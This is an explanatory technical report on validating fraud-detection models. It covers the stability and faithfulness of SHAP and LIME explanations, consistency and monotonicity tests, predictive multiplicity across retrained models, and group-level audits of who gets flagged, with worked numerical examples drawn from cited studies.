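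These results are compatible because many attributions are nearly equal, so a small change in size can reverse their order, as with the 32.2 and 31.2 points in the toy model.

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain cases, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were less stable for the confident cases with several kinds of model. Fraud teams may therefore be wrong to assume that the highest-scoring payments have the clearest reasons.

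One applicant in the German Credit dataset had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The loan amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth. This applicant was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

Using more background rows makes explanations more stable. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top three reasons changed in 49% of comparisons with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600. A popular shortcut is to summarise the background as a few typical cases with K-Means, a clustering method. This made the reasons much more stable, but it also changed the baseline, so they often differed from the reasons computed with the full background. For the decision tree on the same data, the top three differed in 89% of K-Means explanations,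 compared with 6% for random rows.

Hwang and colleagues used versions of SHAP that work with any model, even for their tree models. Many fraud teams can use TreeSHAP instead, which calculates the values exactly rather than estimating them from samples. With a fixed model and background file, it should give the same reasons on every run, but a new background file or a retrained model can still change them.

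A validator should recompute a sample of explanations with two or three defensible background datasets, and again after the model is retrained. If the reasons change after retraining, the explainer may be accurately describing a model that has changed.

### Single-number measures of stability

A fraud study reports much better stability for a tree model, but it measured something different. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 online payments. They drew 30 random subsamples of 200 test payments, ranked the features by overall importance in each, and measured how well the 30 rankings agreed using Kendall's W:

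W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of features. S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. W is 1 when the rankings are identical and near 0 when they show no overall agreement.

| Model | Explanation method | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | TreeSHAP | 0.99 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | Deep SHAP | 0.50 |
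| Transformer | Gradient-based SHAP | 0.51 |
| Graph network | Kernel SHAP on internal values | 1.00 |

Uddin and Aziz consider a W above 0.7 suitable for regulatory documentation. That may be reasonable for a document about the whole model, but it is weak evidence that the reasons given to one customer are reliable, because each ranking is based on an average across 200 payments. Suppose the new device should get 35 points and the unusual amount 30 on every payment, and the explainer adds an independent random error to each, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will then put the two reasons in the wrong order for more than a third of payments, but almost never in an average across 200. W could therefore be close to 1 even if many customers would get a different main reason when the bank ran the explainer again.

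A low W is also hard to interpret. The dataset has 431 input features, and most of them probably matter very little, so their ranks could change without affecting the top reasons given for any payment. The subsamples contain different payments, whose scores may have different causes. The LSTM's W of 0.50 is a good reason to test its individual explanations, but it doesn't show that they are unstable.

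The graph network compresses each payment and its neighbours into 64 internal numbers, and the explainer ranked those numbers rather than the 431 features. The network's perfect score, a W of 1.00, means that the same internal numbers always ranked highest, but an analyst cannot tell from this whether the device or the amount mattered. Perfect agreement across 30 random subsamples is also unusual enough that a validator should confirm that the subsamples differed.

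Another single-number measure is the Explanation Reliability Index, which Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define as

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small, harmless changes. Different versions of the index cover slight noise in the inputs, near-duplicate features, retraining, shifts in the data and the passage of time. The version for duplicates would be useful for a shop that records a new device in two columns.

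The index depends on the scale of the attributions, unless the team standardises them first. If an explanation moves by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17. If the team expresses the same scores as probabilities, the movement is 0.05 and the index is 0.95. The software that always answers "new device" would get a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to be used alongside faithfulness tests.

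### Comparing with a second method

Two methods that estimate the same quantity should agree if they use the same baseline. For the LSTM, Uddin and Aziz compared Deep SHAP with Kernel SHAP on 200 payments and found a rank correlation of 0.49. This suggests that at least one method was inaccurate or that the two used different baselines. It does not mean that the methods agreed on about half of the rankings, as Uddin and Aziz describe it, because a correlation is not a percentage of matching ranks.

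Disagreement between SHAP and LIME is harder to interpret. Because they measure different things, both can be right and still rank the reasons differently.

Agreement can also be misleading. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality. LIME named the same top feature for practically every model and every wine, whereas SHAP's top features differed in 12% of the comparisons between models. The experiment does not show whether the models really relied on one dominant feature or LIME hid their differences.

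When SHAP ranked different features first for two models, the difference often had little to do with how the models behaved. Spieker and colleagues tested whether each model was more sensitive to its own top-ranked feature than the other model was. This was not the case in 66% of comparisons for the wine models, and in 76% for 16 models of Californian house prices. If the explanations for a bank's fraud model change after retraining, the bank should therefore test how the old and new models behave before concluding that the new one relies on different evidence.

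Uddin and Aziz also combined the LSTM and XGBoost, adjusting each model's weight for each payment according to how well the two models' SHAP values agreed. This caught 39.6% of the fraud with a precision of 63.7%, compared with 42.1% and 64.4% with fixed weights, though the changing weights ranked payments slightly better overall. Uddin and Aziz think the LSTM's unreliable explanations are the most likely reason that detection did not improve.

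### Changing the named features

Rerunning an explanation method or trying a second one only tests whether explanations agree with each other. To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, the validator has to change the model's inputs and compare the scores. If the explanation gives a new device as the main reason for a high fraud score, replacing that feature with its baseline value should lower the score more than replacing any other feature.

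When features share points, as the device and the amount do in the toy model, the validator should test the direction and rough order of the changes, not their exact size. In that model, the drops of 50, 45 and 10 points don't all match the attributions of 35, 30 and 10, but they come in the same order.

The validator must also take replacement values from the explanation's own baseline. Suppose the purchase being tested and the baseline purchase both have a new device, and the explanation gives the device an attribution of 0. Replacing the device with its baseline value leaves the score unchanged, which is consistent with the 0. If she switched to a familiar device instead and the score fell, the 0 would look wrong. If the baseline is a set of cases, she can insert the feature's value from each case in turn and average the scores.

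Spieker and colleagues wrote tests of this kind as metamorphic relations. They moved features by a fixed amount and compared the effects with the attributions:

| Rule the prediction broke | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature has more effect than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Changing an "irrelevant" feature has no real effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
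| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The second row gives the share of features that had almost no attribution but still affected the prediction or the explanation when the researchers changed them. Such a failure rate would be a serious problem for a bank that used attributions to show, for example, that its model ignores a customer's postcode.

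But some of these failures probably come from the test. Suppose a model adds 2 points for each standard deviation a payment's amount is above average, and 5 points for each standard deviation its failed logins are above average. If a payment is four standard deviations above average in amount and one in failed logins, a correct explanation attributes 8 points to the amount and 5 to the logins. But moving each feature by one standard deviation changes the score by 2 points for the amount and 5 for the logins, so the test ranks the features in the opposite order. A fixed step suits LIME, which estimates local effects, better than SHAP. Spieker and colleagues treat a broken rule as something to investigate, not as proof that the explainer is wrong.

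Uddin and Aziz instead removed groups of features and measured the change in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random fraudulent payment above a random legitimate one. XGBoost's AUC fell by 0.19 without its top five features and by 0.29 without its top 15, so those features mattered to its performance.

Their opposite test, which keeps only the top features, is less convincing. With five features, they call the LSTM's score of 0.49 close to chance, but XGBoost scored 0.50. With ten features, the LSTM's score was slightly below zero, which is impossible for an AUC, so the scale is unclear. Blanking out more than 400 features also produces a payment unlike any the model was trained on. These results do not show that XGBoost's explanations are more faithful than the LSTM's.

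### When SHAP values carry information about the model

Even a correct and repeatable explanation may reveal very little about how the model treats other cases. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal test for whether an explanation is informative. An outsider who knows what type of model a bank uses and learns that a payment scored 0.85 can rule out every model that would give it another score. If she also learns the SHAP values, she can rule out more models. The explanation is informative if ruling these out leaves a group of models that is less able to fit random labels, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

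By this definition, SHAP values are not informative for decision trees in general. A tree with enough branches can give this payment the same score and attributions while scoring other payments in almost any way. SHAP values become informative if the outsider knows that the tree is shallow. Fraud models often add up hundreds of shallow trees, but the sum is equivalent to one very deep tree, so the result for a single shallow tree doesn't necessarily apply to these models.

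Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. This conclusion is too strong for a validator inside the bank, who can run the model on as many other cases as she likes. The problem is much more serious for a customer or supervisor who receives only the list of reasons.

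A developer can solve the problem by reporting how stable the SHAP values are around the case. In the later paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues call SHAP values locally stable if, for every case x in a region around the explained case x₀,

|φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for every feature j

A case's score is the sum of its SHAP values and the average score, so if each SHAP value stays within its tolerance εⱼ across the region, the score cannot vary there by more than the sum of those tolerances. If similar payments get very different scores, their SHAP values therefore cannot all be stable.

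For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that locally stable values are informative if the tolerances add up to less than the score or less than one minus the score. This is a weak condition. Suppose a payment scores 0.85, the threshold is 0.60, and each of 20 features has a tolerance of 0.03. The tolerances add up to 0.60, which is less than the score of 0.85, so the explanation counts as informative, but similar payments could score anywhere from 0.25 to 1. To guarantee that all of them would also be flagged, the tolerances would have to add up to less than 0.25.

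Their card for SHAP shows the region that contains the 50 most similar cases, the SHAP values of those cases, and how far the score moves when each feature changes. If the range of movement is wide, a reader should not use the SHAP values to predict how the score would change. The examples concern heart disease, and the researchers leave user tests to future work, so it is not yet known whether a card would stop a fraud analyst from misreading an explanation.

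### What to accept, repeat or reject

No study has established a pass mark. Hwang and colleagues offer the four-out-of-five rule only as an illustration, but it is a sensible place to start. A validator can accept a reason if it appears in the top three in at least four of five runs, remains in the list after a reasonable change to the background data, and resetting it to its baseline value lowers the score. With TreeSHAP and a fixed background file, all five runs should match. The validator should judge each reason separately, because a list may contain two reliable reasons and a third that changes from run to run. These checks assume that nobody has built the explainer to mislead. Detecting that requires other tests.

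If the reasons swap ranks because their attributions are nearly equal, she should repeat the analysis. Using more background rows or feature combinations, or adding related columns together, may settle the order. If it doesn't, the bank should present the reasons as tied. When two methods disagree, she should check that they used the same baseline and scale before concluding that either is wrong.

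Repeating the test on every flag could take a long time. One of Hwang and colleagues' configurations took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases once, roughly ten seconds per case. A random sample is usually enough. If 200 randomly chosen flags all pass, that gives about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

An explanation should not be relied on if the team cannot produce its baseline, if changing the main reason does not change the score, or if the reasons are internal numbers that nobody can translate into facts about the payment. Nor should a high Kendall's W be treated as evidence about individual customers. When an explanation is rejected, the flag may still be correct, but an analyst has to judge the payment from its records.

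## Testing whether like cases get like decisions

Even before any fraud labels arrive, a bank can catch some of its model's mistakes by scoring related cases and looking for contradictions. If the model flags a payment from "Mary O'Brien" and approves an otherwise identical one from "MARY O'BRIEN", one of the two decisions is wrong, whether or not the payment was fraudulent.

### Why a contradiction reveals a mistake

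Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this idea in general form. They wanted to test models whose answers people cannot mark, such as chess programs that play better than any human. Each of their rules has a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q that the correct answers must meet whenever P holds. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

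P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the O'Brien example, P is that the two payments differ only in capital letters, and Q is that they get the same decision. One violation proves the model is wrong about at least one of the payments, but doesn't show which one. A pass proves much less, because a tester can try only some of the possible inputs.

The legal experiment by Fluri and his colleagues has the same problem of missing outcomes as fraud detection, because if a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended. They gave the records of 1,560 suspects to GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model from OpenAI, and asked whether each suspect should get bail. They also wrote ten altered records for each suspect, each clearly better or worse than the real one, by changing the seriousness of the alleged crime or the number of earlier crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), the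 model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. The failure rate is presumably higher among the suspects it refused, because the model could not make this error with anyone who got bail on the real record.

They also trained a smaller language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and then reworded one fact in each case. Rewording a random fact changed only a few predictions, all of them close to 50%. Rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation. A fraud tester can likewise start by changing the features with the highest attributions.

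### Replaying a case

The simplest test changes nothing. The tester scores a stored case again and checks that

f(x) = f₀(x)

where f₀(x) is the score in the log. If she replays the £900 transfer a month later, the phone is no longer new and the payee is no longer a stranger. She therefore needs the feature values as they stood at two that morning, along with the model version, the threshold and any fixed rules that applied. A team that stores only the raw payment cannot run this test properly.

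If the team stores both the raw payment and the features computed from it, she can replay the decision from each. A mismatch that appears only when she starts from the raw payment points to the software that computes the features, not to the model.

A model made of decision trees should return the same score every time it scores the same transaction, apart from rounding in the last decimal places. Any larger difference means that some part of the system is random, the record is incomplete, or someone has changed the model or the log.

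It makes sense to replay each case unchanged before altering it, because otherwise the tester may blame capital letters for a difference that would have appeared anyway. Fluri and colleagues found that rewording a question often changed language models' forecasts of events. To check whether randomness was the cause, they asked the same questions four times without rewording them, and concluded that it explained less than 20% of the large contradictions.

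### Changes that should not matter

An invariance test changes a detail that has no bearing on fraud. The altered case x′ should get nearly the same score as the original:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance that the tester sets in advance. Putting the sender's name in capitals is one such change. It can raise the score if the software treats the capitalized spelling as different from the name on the account, which switches on a "name mismatch" feature. Hyphens, accents and apostrophes can cause the same fault, so it may affect some groups of customers more than others.

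Another test sends the same fields in a different order. If the software reads values by position rather than by name, it may read the hour as the amount. This mistake can appear when a merchant updates its checkout page, and the model's accuracy on old test data would not reveal it.

A small change in score can change the decision. If the threshold is 60 and the score moves from 59.9 to 60.1, the difference may be within the test's tolerance, but the customer's payment no longer goes through. The tester should therefore count changed decisions as well as changed scores.

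### Changes that should move the score one way

A monotonicity test adds a sign of risk and checks that the score does not fall:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

A chargeback is a card payment that the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. Suppose a shop's customer has one chargeback that the bank confirmed as fraud, and the tester adds another. The customer's fraud score should then rise or stay the same.

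*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) defines two versions of this rule. The weak version applies only to cases that are identical except for the chosen feature. The strong version applies however much the other features differ, so a customer with two chargebacks would have to score at least as high as every customer with one, however suspicious the other customer's purchase was. No sensible fraud model would pass the strong version, so the weak version is the one to use. The paper also defines a version for groups of features that rise together, which suits chargebacks because an extra one raises both the count and the rate.

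A model can break the rule even if no example in its training data does. Sharma and Wehrheim give a small decision tree for loans that classifies all of its training cases correctly. The tree assigns an applicant with an income of $30,000 a high loan if the employment contract has a duration of 9, but only a medium loan if the duration is 10.

In fraud data, the bank's own decisions could produce this kind of reversal. If the bank closes most accounts after a third confirmed chargeback, the few that stay open are those an investigator reviewed and cleared. A model trained on the surviving accounts could learn to treat three chargebacks as safer than two.

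### Writing rules that hold for fraud

According to *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021), the main difficulty of metamorphic testing is defining the rules, because they amount to a definition of what the application means. A fraud team has to decide which facts should raise suspicion, and a software tester cannot do that alone.

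*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes a procedure for hospital models that a fraud team could adapt. Each rule needs a written source, a plain reason and a record of whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same. Two or three doctors review each rule, and the team revises or drops any with less than 80% agreement, so a single objection is enough. The team also checks on past data that the outcome moves in the expected direction, and limits the size of each change to what happens in practice.

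For a fraud model, the reviewers would be investigators, and the source might be the bank's own description of a known type of fraud. A usable set of rules could begin like this:

| Change to the case | Expected score | Fields to change with it | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's name in capitals | Same | None | None |
| Fields sent in another order | Same | None | None |
| One more confirmed chargeback on the card | Not lower | Chargeback rate, disputed amount, days since the last one | The bank has since replaced the card |
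| Amount 10% higher | Not lower | Ratio to the customer's usual amount, total for the day | Tiny payments, which thieves use to test cards |
| Receiving account a year older | Not higher | Date of opening | An old account that has just come back into use |

The third column keeps the altered cases realistic. If a customer has made 20 purchases and had one chargeback, her chargeback rate is 5%. A tester who raises the number of chargebacks to two must also raise the rate to 10%, or the model will receive data that no real customer could have, as can also happen with interventional attributions.

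Wu and colleagues use fixed tolerances of 0.01 for rules about direction and 0.05 for rules about invariance, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 0.05 is too loose for fraud. If a model estimates probabilities, a payment's estimated chance of fraud could rise from 1% to 5%, a fivefold increase, and still pass. For replay and formatting tests, the tolerance should be zero apart from rounding, because the features should be identical once the software has cleaned the input. A nonzero tolerance makes sense when the tester changes the case slightly, for example by adding a penny to the amount.

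When a case breaks a rule, the tester should first check that the altered case is possible and that only the intended detail changed. She can then show both versions to an investigator, without the scores, and ask which looks riskier. If he agrees with the model and can explain why, the rule needs an exception. She should write the exception as a condition on the case, such as "the bank has replaced the card since the chargeback", and apply it to every case from then on. The team should not accept "the model has learned something subtle" as a condition, because that could excuse any failure.

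The heart-disease pilot by Wu and colleagues shows why expert review of the rules matters. They tested three models on 61 patients. One rule was that swapping a patient's sex should not change the predicted risk, and the models broke it for 28% to 87% of patients. But men and women differ in their risk of heart disease, so even an accurate model can break this rule. The researchers had not yet done the expert review they propose, which might well have removed the rule.

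Another rule was that a worse reading for ST depression, a measure from a heart test, should not lower the predicted risk. A worse reading lowered the predicted risk for 77% to 87% of patients, depending on the model. When so many cases fail in the same direction, the tester should suspect a mistake in the rule or the data, such as reversed labels, before looking for a subtle fault in the model.

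The pilot also produced a misleading violation rate of 0%. The researchers deliberately reversed the sign of every blood-pressure value and retrained the models. Their filter for unrealistic cases then excluded all 61 patients, because blood pressure can't be negative, and this left no pairs to compare. A test report should therefore always give the number of pairs compared.

### Generating tests automatically

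Once a rule is written down, software can apply it to thousands of cases. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces a small language for this called Nomos. A Nomos rule has a condition that the altered case must meet, the code that runs the model, and the relation that must hold between the outputs. One rule in the paper takes a person's criminal record, adds between one and ten felonies, discards the case if the total exceeds 20, and checks that the predicted risk of reoffending does not fall.

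Researchers wrote 30 rules for models of several kinds and generated 5,000 test cases for each. The models broke 24 of the rules. On a German credit dataset, a neural network and a decision tree each broke six of ten rules, including rules such as "a worse credit history should not make someone more likely to get credit".

Passes also need careful interpretation. For four of the six rules that no model broke, the feature almost never affected the output. A fraud model that ignores chargebacks would pass the chargeback rule. The tester should therefore report how often the score changed, and if a model passes only because its score never changed, she should ask why it doesn't use the feature.

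Randomly chosen test cases can miss rare failures. Sharma and Wehrheim search for these failures by training a decision tree to imitate the model. A solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions, then looks for pairs of cases that break the rule in the tree. The software tries each pair on the real model. If the pair also breaks the rule there, it is a genuine failure. If not, the software uses the result to improve the imitation. In tests on 90 models, this method could find more failures than random methods, and faster.

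Fluri and colleagues found a similar result for chess. A search that repeatedly modified the most promising positions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. The chess program was usually consistent, but in rare positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimate of a player's chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points.

Developers can also use the failures to improve the model. Christakis and colleagues did this for a program that learns to land a simulated spacecraft, and reduced failures in eight out of ten training runs without generally harming performance. Many fraud teams can act more directly, because common tree software can prevent the score from falling as a chosen feature rises. The model then passes the weak test for that feature automatically. It can still fail when the tester updates the related fields, for example if the team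 constrained the chargeback count but not the chargeback rate.

Once a developer has trained a model against a rule, that rule is no longer an independent test of the model. When Fluri and his colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give consistent answers to a question and its opposite, large contradictions of that kind fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but contradictions between reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An independent validator should therefore reserve some rules that the developers have not seen.

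### How much a sample of tests can show

Suppose a tester takes 1,000 random flagged payments, puts the senders' names in capitals, and finds that 18 of the payments lose their flags. The flip rate is 1.8%, but another 1,000 payments would give a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.018, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%. In the earlier example of a million payments with 5,795 flags, that interval means 66 to 164 flags would depend on capital letters.

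If the decision had changed for none of the 1,000 payments, the true rate of change could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no changes is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 5%. As a rule of thumb, if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n.

This matters more for payments that the system approved. The example has 994,205 of them, so a flip rate of 0.3% would produce nearly 3,000 new flags, increasing the total number of flags by about half. Finding no flips among 1,000 approved payments is therefore weak evidence. These tests need no labels and take little compute, so the tester can run 100,000. Finding no flips would then still be consistent with a rate of up to about 30 new flags per million payments.

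The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Ten altered versions of the same payment are not independent, so the tester should count payments with at least one failure rather than each failed version. Fifty payments from one merchant may not be independent either, because the same fault in its checkout software could make them all fail.

The interval also applies only to random samples, which are good for measuring how common failures are. A search program is good for finding failures, but if it finds them in 9% of the cases it tries, that does not mean that 9% of customers are affected.

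Small improvements may also be due to chance. If the team fixes the name-matching software and a fresh sample of 1,000 payments gives 10 flips where the old sample gave 18, a difference that large would arise fairly often even if the fix had done nothing. Running the same 1,000 payments through both versions gives a much clearer comparison.

### Scoring the same case with retrained models

In the remaining test, the case stays the same and the model changes. The team retrains the model with a new random seed, or with slightly different training data, and checks whether the new version d₂ makes the same decision as the old one:

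d₂(x) = d₁(x)

The two models may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a customer, which is called predictive multiplicity. If the model trained with one seed blocks her payment and the model trained with another approves it, the bank cannot justify the block by citing the first model's accuracy, because the second is just as accurate.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of it. They start with the model h₀ that the organisation would deploy and consider the set S of all models whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one model in S would decide differently:

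α = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the organisation switched to a single other model in S:

δ = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a bank takes 1,000 flagged payments and retrains its model three times. The new models drop 40, 60 and 50 of the flags, and 110 different payments lose their flag at least once. The discrepancy is 6% (60 of the 1,000 payments), which shows how much disruption a single switch of model could cause. The ambiguity is 11% (110 of the 1,000), which shows how many customers' decisions depend on the choice of model.

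Fraud scores often matter even when they do not cross a blocking threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extends both measures to scores by counting a conflict whenever two models' scores for a case differ by more than a chosen amount. In one of its examples, two models make the same yes-or-no decision for every case but give one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. The paper also reports the range of scores that near-equal models can give a case. At the online merchant whose review band ran from 500 to 617, a purchase with possible scores from 480 to 630 could be approved, reviewed or blocked depending on the model.

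### How often near-equal models disagree

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity on eight American datasets about defendants and prisoners, with outcomes such as rearrest or failure to appear in court. Depending on the dataset, between 4% and 53% of people got conflicting predictions from linear models whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

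These figures come from a search for the worst case. For each person, the software looked for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction, then checked whether its error rate was close enough to the best. Ordinary training might never produce that model. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, ambiguity on the same data was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. A bank that retrains with new seeds is doing something closer to the second experiment, which can show that multiplicity exists but can't rule out more multiplicity than the bank finds.

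A recent study found much more agreement than theory guarantees. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records of more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia to build 78 scorecards with similar error rates. For each person, they calculated the share of pairs of models that agreed. If k of K models predict that someone will return to prison, that share is

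[ k(k − 1) + (K − k)(K − k − 1) ] / [ K(K − 1) ]

With ten models split seven to three, for example, 53% of the pairs agree. Across the people in the test data, pairwise agreement averaged 91%. Singh and Castillo also derive the lowest possible average for a given error rate. Their single scorecards were wrong roughly 35% of the time on the test data, and if each model has that error rate, the minimum is about 54%.

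The 91% cannot be compared directly with the figures from Marx and colleagues because it measures something else. All 78 models gave the same decision for nearly 70% of people, so at least one model differed for about 30%. That 30% is the closer equivalent of ambiguity, and it is well within the earlier range of 4% to 53%. More reassuringly, the disagreement was concentrated among people whose scores were close to the threshold, where decisions are least certain anyway.

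The models agreed this often even though they gave very different weights to the same features. A bank could therefore retrain its model and keep nearly all its decisions while the reasons for them changed. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been high partly because they required each score to move in a sensible direction and kept error rates similar across groups. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that fairness adjustments can instead reduce agreement. When predicting students' performance, models with different seeds mostly agreed until the researchers adjusted them to even out errors between groups. Accuracy then fell only slightly, but the predictions for 20% of the students became comparable to a coin toss.

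More accurate models have less room to disagree. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed ε plus twice the deployed model's error rate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with more capacity to fit complex patterns were more accurate and disagreed less about individual patients.

For fraud, this bound is much less reassuring than it looks. Suppose two models each perform like the one in the million-payment example, with 800 frauds caught, 200 missed and 4,995 false positives. If their mistakes do not overlap, they disagree on 10,390 payments, or about 1% of the total, but share only 600 of the 5,795 flags each one raises. A report of "99% agreement between retrained models" would be true, but about nine in ten flags would depend on which model the bank deployed, so agreement should be measured among flagged payments.

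A fraud team also cannot copy the tolerance of one percentage point. When 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a program that never flags anything has an error rate of 0.1% and would count as nearly equal to a perfect model. It is better to define two models as nearly equal if they catch almost the same share of fraud at the same number of false positives.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that measuring multiplicity is a suitable way for providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union to meet their legal duty to give information about performance for specific individuals. The paper adds that this may be especially important when the cases a system handles differ from its training data. Such differences are normal in fraud detection because thieves change their methods.

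### Human review, averaging and the lowest score

Suppose three about equally good models score a purchase at 55, 62 and 66, and the threshold is 60. The bank could send the purchase to an analyst because the models disagree. It could average the scores to 61 and flag the purchase, or take the lowest score, 55, and let it through.

Human review suits cases where analysts can get more evidence, for example by phoning the customer. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that if an organisation defers every conflicted case, ambiguity is the share of cases it defers. With an ambiguity of 11% among 5,795 flags, analysts would get about 640 cases per million payments for this reason alone. Review does not remove arbitrariness if analysts have only the same features as the models, because two analysts may disagree too. Singh and Castillo did not test human review.

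Averaging makes the outcome depend less on any one seed. Long and colleagues prove that the probability of two such averages disagreeing falls exponentially as each includes more models. But the bank then has to train, store and monitor all of them. Singh and Castillo object that combining models makes decisions harder to interpret. The objection is fair for majority votes, but the average of several points-based scorecards is itself a points-based scorecard. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that most of the models share.

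Singh and Castillo prefer the lowest risk, so that a person counts as high-risk only if all 78 models agree. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. On releases from 2019, the results were:

| | Single scorecard (average of ten) | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated high-risk, among those who did not return to prison | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among those who did return | 17.0% | 31.1% |
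| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The balanced accuracy is practically the same, so the method mainly exchanged one kind of error for another. Raising the threshold of a single model would do that too, so a fair test would compare the two at the same number of false positives. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the training data also helped the method, which lowers everyone's score. The training set contained too few people who had stayed out of prison, because the researchers could not confirm that outcome for recent releases.

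The legal argument applies fairly well to a benefit agency deciding whom to investigate, since a wrong flag mainly harms the claimant. It is weaker for payments, because if a thief has taken over a customer's account, approving a doubtful payment costs the customer her money. Taking the lowest score also helps a thief who can try repeatedly, because he needs a low score from only one of the models.

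How much these remedies achieve depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In the extreme example where the models share no mistakes, flagging a payment only when both models flag it would remove all 9,990 false positives, but would catch 600 frauds instead of the 800 each model caught alone. This rule would change nothing if the two models made exactly the same mistakes.

### Mistakes that every version makes

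The main limit of consistency testing is that it can't detect mistakes a model makes consistently. Long and colleagues note that when two models are wrong about exactly the same cases, their ambiguity is zero, because they never disagree. A program that never flagged anything would pass all four kinds of test. It would give the same answer on every replay, ignore capitalization, never lower a score when a chargeback appeared, and agree with its retrained copies.

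In a more realistic case, a customer clears her browser's cookies, and her device is wrongly recorded as new. Every replay and every retrained model flags her purchase because they all receive the same false record.

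## Auditing who gets flagged across a whole caseload

A fraud model can make the same mistake about one group of people every time. It will still pass a replay test, and its explanation of each flag may be faithful and stable. To find the mistake, auditors have to count the flags for each group across the whole caseload and compare them with what investigators found.

### How correct explanations can hide a pattern

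Suppose a benefit agency removes nationality from its fraud model but keeps a variable for whether the claimant has passed a language test. Claimants who have not passed get 10 points added to their score. When the model flags one of them, the explanation correctly attributes 10 points to the language test on every run. But if 40% of foreign nationals and 10% of citizens have not passed, foreign nationals get those points four times as often. An analyst who reads one explanation at a time cannot see this difference.

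The language test is a proxy here, a feature that carries information about group membership that the model isn't given directly. Postcodes often work the same way, and several features that look harmless on their own can together act as a proxy. Auditors still need a record of nationality after it is removed from the model, because without one they cannot count how many foreign nationals were flagged.

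### Four measures for each group

Suppose the agency's model scores 10,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B. It flags 1,000 claims in A, and investigators confirm 210 of them as fraud. It flags 2,000 in B, and investigators confirm 240. Investigators also check a random sample of unflagged claims from each group and find fraud in 3% of each sample, which implies about 270 missed frauds in A and 240 in B.

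In the formulas, TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong ones, and TN the number of legitimate claims that the model did not flag.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all claims | 10% | 20% |
| Share of flags confirmed | TP / (TP + FP) | 21% | 12% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the group | FP / all claims | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 8.3% | 18.5% |

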